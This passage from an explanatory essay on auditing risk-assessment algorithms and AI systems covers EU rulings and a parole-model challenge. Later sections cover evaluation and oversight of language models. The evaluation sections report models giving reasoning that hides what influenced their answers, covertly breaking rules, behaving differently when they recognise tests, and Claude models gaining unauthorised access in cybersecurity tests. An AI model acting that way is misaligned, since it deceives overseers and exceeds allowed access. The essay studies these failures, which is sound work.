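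Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad reading could turn the Act into a law about statistics in general, covering many everyday formulas in education and finance, while a narrow reading could exclude a formula that affects someone's liberty, even though the Act was written partly for such cases. The definition also requires a machine, so a points table might be covered only when it runs on a computer. The EU Court of Justice will have to decide how to read the definition. The mistakes in OxRec are an argument for the broad reading, because its formula was simple and still needed testing and documentation.

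### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people some rights over automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Police and prosecutors mostly fall under a separate directive with a similar rule. But the Dutch inspectors applied the GDPR to the probation service and found that the service had not done the required data protection assessment for any of its four risk tools.

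In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender turned down a loan applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighed the facts, and argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation, since the lender did not know the formula and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

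A similar gap exists when a vendor supplies a risk score and an official makes the decision. Evidence is needed to show whether the official draws strongly on the score, and the Dutch probation service's records were not sufficient to show this for OxRec.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might satisfy the requirement by explaining how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

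This is more than Loomis got. Anyone can work out that kind of explanation from a published formula such as the PSA's by changing one fact and adding up the points again. People are tempted to ask a language model for its reasons instead of changing a fact and comparing the results.

### When a language model gives the reasons

Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost any answer, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Researchers test for this by changing something in the question and checking whether it appears in the reasoning.

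In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and examined only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the explanation was plausible but gave no sign that the hint had changed the answer. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so detail does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

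How faithful a model appears depends heavily on the test. Planted hints are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave reasons each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, although the same Claude model usually failed to mention planted hints.

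In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models job applications that differed only in names suggesting the applicant's race and sex. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or sex as a reason.

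In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden influences. Their program lists facts that might matter, creates versions of each file with and without them, and flags any fact that shifts decisions but rarely appears in the reasoning. In tests on hiring, loans and university admissions, it found both known biases, by sex and race, and biases that nobody had specified in advance, such as a preference related to how formally an applicant wrote.

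*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluator METR, is more encouraging. METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing to use them, and the reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is a better guide when a task needs many steps. The result is less reassuring for risk ratings, because a model can associate an address or a diagnosis with danger without writing out any steps.

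Newer models are far more capable than most of those in the 2025 studies, and may give unfaithful explanations at different rates. But a person challenging a decision needs to know whether one particular explanation is true, and even a low average rate would not show that. Judges' stated reasons can also be incomplete or wrong, but it is fairly easy to give a model the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

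### A challenge worked through

Suppose a parole agency uses a language model to read case files, rate people as low, medium or high risk, and write a paragraph of reasons for each rating. A man asks to have his electronic tag removed. The model rates him high risk and lists missed appointments and unstable housing as the reasons, and an officer refuses the request. The man suspects the real cause was a stay in a psychiatric hospital four years ago, which the reasons do not mention.

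His lawyer first asks the agency to preserve the exact model, instructions and settings it used. Vendors update and retire models, and a test on a newer one would be weak evidence about the original rating. Preserving the system makes later tests relevant, but does not show whether the rating was right. If the old version is gone, the agency may be unable to defend the rating, though the loss does not show that the rating was wrong.

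A person challenging a decision can check the logs, which should contain the file as the model received it, the full output, and the times when the officer opened the rating and recorded a decision. The logs could prove that the file included someone else's missed appointment, or that the officer recorded a decision 20 seconds after opening the rating. They cannot show what drove the model's answer or what the officer was thinking. If the agency deletes logs after six months, a slow appeal might come too late to use them.

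Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different ratings. The lawyer's expert runs the unchanged file 100 times and gets "high" 62 times and "medium" 38 times. The man's rating depended partly on chance, which is a strong reason to reconsider it but doesn't show which rating is correct. Getting the same rating all 100 times wouldn't show that it was correct either.

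**Change one fact at a time.** The expert then runs altered versions of the file, 100 times each:

| File given to the model | "High" ratings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 |
| Without the missed appointments | 58 |
| Without the housing problems | 60 |
| Without either | 55 |
| Without the hospital stay | 31 |

With 100 runs of each version, a difference of less than about 14 high ratings could easily be chance. Removing the hospital stay halves the number of high ratings, so the stay clearly influences the model on this file, although it is not among the stated reasons. The stated reasons have a much smaller effect, if any. With 1,000 runs of each version, the expert could detect a difference of about four percentage points.

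The row with both stated reasons removed is needed because either one alone can be enough to produce a high rating. Removing only one would then change nothing, even if removing both would change the rating. The expert must also check that the altered file makes sense. If it leaves out the hospital stay but still mentions medication from the hospital, the model may infer the stay, and the test will then understate the stay's effect.

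These results describe how the model tends to treat this file. They cannot prove what caused the original output, which might have been "high" even without the hospital stay. Testing whether the model treats psychiatric patients unfairly in general would take paired versions of many people's files. A court has to decide whether using the hospital stay was unlawful, and only outcome data could show whether such a stay predicts reoffending.

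With this evidence, the man can ask for a new decision by an officer who has seen neither the rating nor its reasons, because seeing them first may influence the result, as scores did in the experiments with volunteers. The new officer should get a corrected file, hear the man's account and write down reasons before seeing the model's output. A different result would not prove that the first was a mistake, because two careful officers can disagree. The new officer may also refuse to remove the tag, but the man could then question a named person about the reasons.

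## Auditing more capable AI systems: what carries over and what does not

A language model that rates parole files does one narrow job, and an expert can test it by running altered copies of a file. Many current AI systems do far more varied work. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may take hundreds of steps and produce nothing like a score. An auditor still has to answer the questions that caused trouble with risk scores: what the test measures, which people and which version of the system it covers, whether the tested system is the one in use, what people do with the output, and who is free to check.

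### What a test score stands for

Arrests are an imperfect stand-in for crimes, and other fields have similar problems. Coston gives an example from Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag benefit fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department instead used whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. This treats honest mistakes as fraud.

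Developers of language models report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a marking scheme. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About half were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that was not clearly defined, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Criminal risk scores at least predict something definite, since people can agree on what counts as a new arrest.

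Programming benchmarks usually count code as correct if it passes automatic tests. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluator METR examined whether code that passes is also ready to use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed the passing code and found that none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation. Newer models write much better code, but automatic tests still do not cover everything a project needs.

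METR could resolve the question by reading the code. Researchers cannot check arrest data in the same way, because they cannot go back and observe the crimes that police missed. In this respect, an AI benchmark can be easier to check than a risk score, as long as experts can recognise a good answer and have time to mark a sample.

No expert can yet audit a model for alignment, which is whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Validation studies of COMPAS did not have this problem, because nobody was training the formula to pass them.

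Some tests have also become too easy. METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit to the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

Once models pass most of the tests, developers may turn to weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's case about what the models could do relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answered no to a question, as many as 17% of all employees could still plausibly answer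 yes.

METR (2026) also criticised the framing of the questions and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### Which people, which version, which wording

A validation study of a pretrial tool covers a known group, such as everyone released in one county over two years. A general-purpose model has no such group, because it may summarise a parole file for one user and draft a complaint to a landlord for another. Its error rate on the first task is weak evidence of its error rate on the second. An auditor therefore has to choose a use and collect files typical of it before measuring anything.

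Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for instance by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. These edits made the language models they tested 7–9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. A patient who writes badly could therefore get worse advice than someone with the same symptoms who writes well. The PSA does not need this kind of test, because a prior conviction adds the same points however a clerk describes it.

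An overall detention rate may not reveal that a system's recommendations change with the wording of a file. Suppose rewording 1,000 files changes the recommendation from "release" to "detain" in 50 of them and from "detain" to "release" in another 50. The detention rate stays the same, but 100 people get a different recommendation for no good reason. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the recommendations for the two versions of each file.

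Models also change faster than risk scores. PATTERN changed twice in its first three years, so a slow review could still describe the tool in use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but METR published it 16 weeks later, and AI companies can release new models in that time. A two-year follow-up, normal for a risk score, would probably describe a model that few people still used.

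Rare failures require very large tests. If a model makes no serious mistake in n independent tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For 3,000 tests without a mistake, that is

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

A service that handles a million requests a day could then make up to 1,000 serious mistakes daily. This estimate holds only if the test requests are a random sample of real ones and the model behaves the same way on both.

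### Whether the tested system is the one in use

OxRec's published formula differed from the program that Dutch probation staff ran. A language model in use can differ from the underlying model in more ways, because the company deploying it writes instructions that users may never see, connects tools, chooses settings and adds filters that block some requests. An auditor who tests only the underlying model could miss a fault in any of these, or report a problem that the filters would have stopped.

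Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often the released models would do this.

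Anthropic found three of the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering records for METR, the company came across relevant transcripts that this search had missed, and it then found the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those without finding any other incidents as serious. People could not have read that many records. But either automated pass could have missed something, so an outside auditor would want to plant known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

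Outside evaluators have also tended to test models late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release, although a company's own staff may use a model long before that. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

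Even when an auditor tests the right version of a model, the model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also contained more remarks that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited out such remarks, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement may have come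 from recognising the tests.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites further work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of testing and oversight affected their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

To see how much this could distort an audit, suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 80% of tests, and misclassifies 10% of real tasks as tests.

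rate in testing: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

rate in use: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.7%

The audit would find less than half the true rate, and more tests would not correct the underestimate. Records of real use would help, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested then. Risk scores don't have this problem, since a formula gives the same result in a study as in a courtroom. The closest parallel to the model is a judge in a laboratory experiment, who knows that no real defendant will go to jail.

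### What professionals do with the advice

Some of the clearest trials of professionals using language models come from medicine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on written cases and gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-4. That group scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the other doctors and about as well as GPT-4 alone. By contrast, most of the volunteers in Green and Chen's experiment on risk scores did worse than the tool that advised them.

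That result depends on the advice being good. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate mistakes in three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw the flawed advice averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, but auditors can use its design to check whether users catch a model's mistakes, which testing the model alone would not show.

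Both trials used cases on paper. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and raised warnings and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those clinicians' patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. As in Dane County, a change in decisions did not lead to a measurable change in outcomes. However, most patients recovered anyway, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped conduct the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

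People can misjudge whether AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced developers work on 246 programming tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved so much, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be wary of staff surveys and endorsements like that of the Wisconsin commissioner who was sure the PSA improved outcomes.

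Other researchers have tested language models as judges rather than advisers. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Changing the prompt did not make it act more like the judges. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a dispute over which state's law applied, while federal judges did so about half the time.

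It is unclear whether GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy is a strength. The model did better than the judges if sympathy is only a source of error, but it may have missed something important if the law leaves room for mercy. Risk assessment mostly avoids this difficulty because a new arrest either happens or does not. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the correctness of a legal opinion and the right size of a damages award are intrinsically hard to measure. A court would have to decide what counts as a good judgment before anyone could measure how often a model produces one.

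### Who checks, and what they may publish

ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates from public records. Outsiders cannot audit an unreleased AI model that way, because the company holds the model, the training records and the transcripts of its staff using it. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information with the evaluator METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

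In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

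Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for METR. The review was done without that access. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can no longer veto them, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

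Giving an auditor deeper access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data about how far AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its companion review of the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

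OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable.

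Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is not being paid and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

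*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of an unusual rule in its terms: Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

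| | Access | Company's control over publication | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, at Anthropic | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| METR, on AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Redacted most of the most informative evidence | Risk low; early warning threshold possibly crossed |
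| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months; training, tests and internal use | May request redactions; limits on using conversations | Two reports planned |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | May request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Report planned |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to how little the assessors at OpenAI can see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that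 it expects the relationships to deepen.

The redactions also limit what outsiders can check. Barenstein could find ProPublica's mistake in the Broward County data only because ProPublica had released its files. Outsiders cannot repeat that kind of check on an assessment when the company has removed its main evidence. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but readers cannot judge whether each redaction served it. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the assessment they have to take on trust.

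In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The October terms came a month later and address neither point. In METR's favour, it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, even when it agreed with the conclusion.

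Developers' studies of violence risk tools differ in their results from independent ones, which suggests that an evaluator's ties to a developer deserve attention. But Hester and Labrecque, who could read PATTERN's code, found its errors while the Justice Department was paying them. Full access and freedom to publish can make the work of an evaluator with close ties to a company more credible, but so far no arrangement at Anthropic or OpenAI offers both without limits.

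### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires organisations to keep records of the data and design choices behind them. A manager who rejects an applicant may not know the real reason, or may not admit it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to American employers and found that the employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names. An auditor with access to a hiring model could run the same résumés through it in a day, then change another detail and run them again. Researchers tested Llama 3 on old Dane County bail cases in a similar way, with no need for new hearings.

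The advantage disappears without access. Loomis could not rerun COMPAS even once with a different answer. Even someone who can query a language model freely may not know the instructions or settings an agency uses with it.

Lessons from formulas with nine inputs may also transfer poorly to systems that accept any text. The Dutch inspectors could calculate OxRec's result for all of the about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but no auditor could test even the sensible ones, so any audit of a language model must rely on a sample.

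The case for replacing complex models with simple ones is also weaker here. Simple formulas do well with a few facts about age and criminal history, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning gains most from richer material such as text, sound and video. A points table cannot summarise a 200-page case file, so a court that wants a summary cannot avoid a language model's problems by choosing a published formula.

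Other lessons apply however many inputs a system has. An auditor can compare any running system with its documentation, keep a copy of the version tested, and check whether users notice planted mistakes.

The lack of outcomes is harder to overcome. New arrests are common enough that researchers can use a few thousand cases to measure how well a tool like the PSA predicts them. Some AI systems make similar predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and researchers can validate them in much the same way. Legal advice may never lead to an event that proves it right or wrong, so auditors have to rely on experts, who may disagree. There are no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened. METR's reviewers therefore had to judge Anthropic's argument about what its models could do. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that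 reason will become less reassuring as the models improve.
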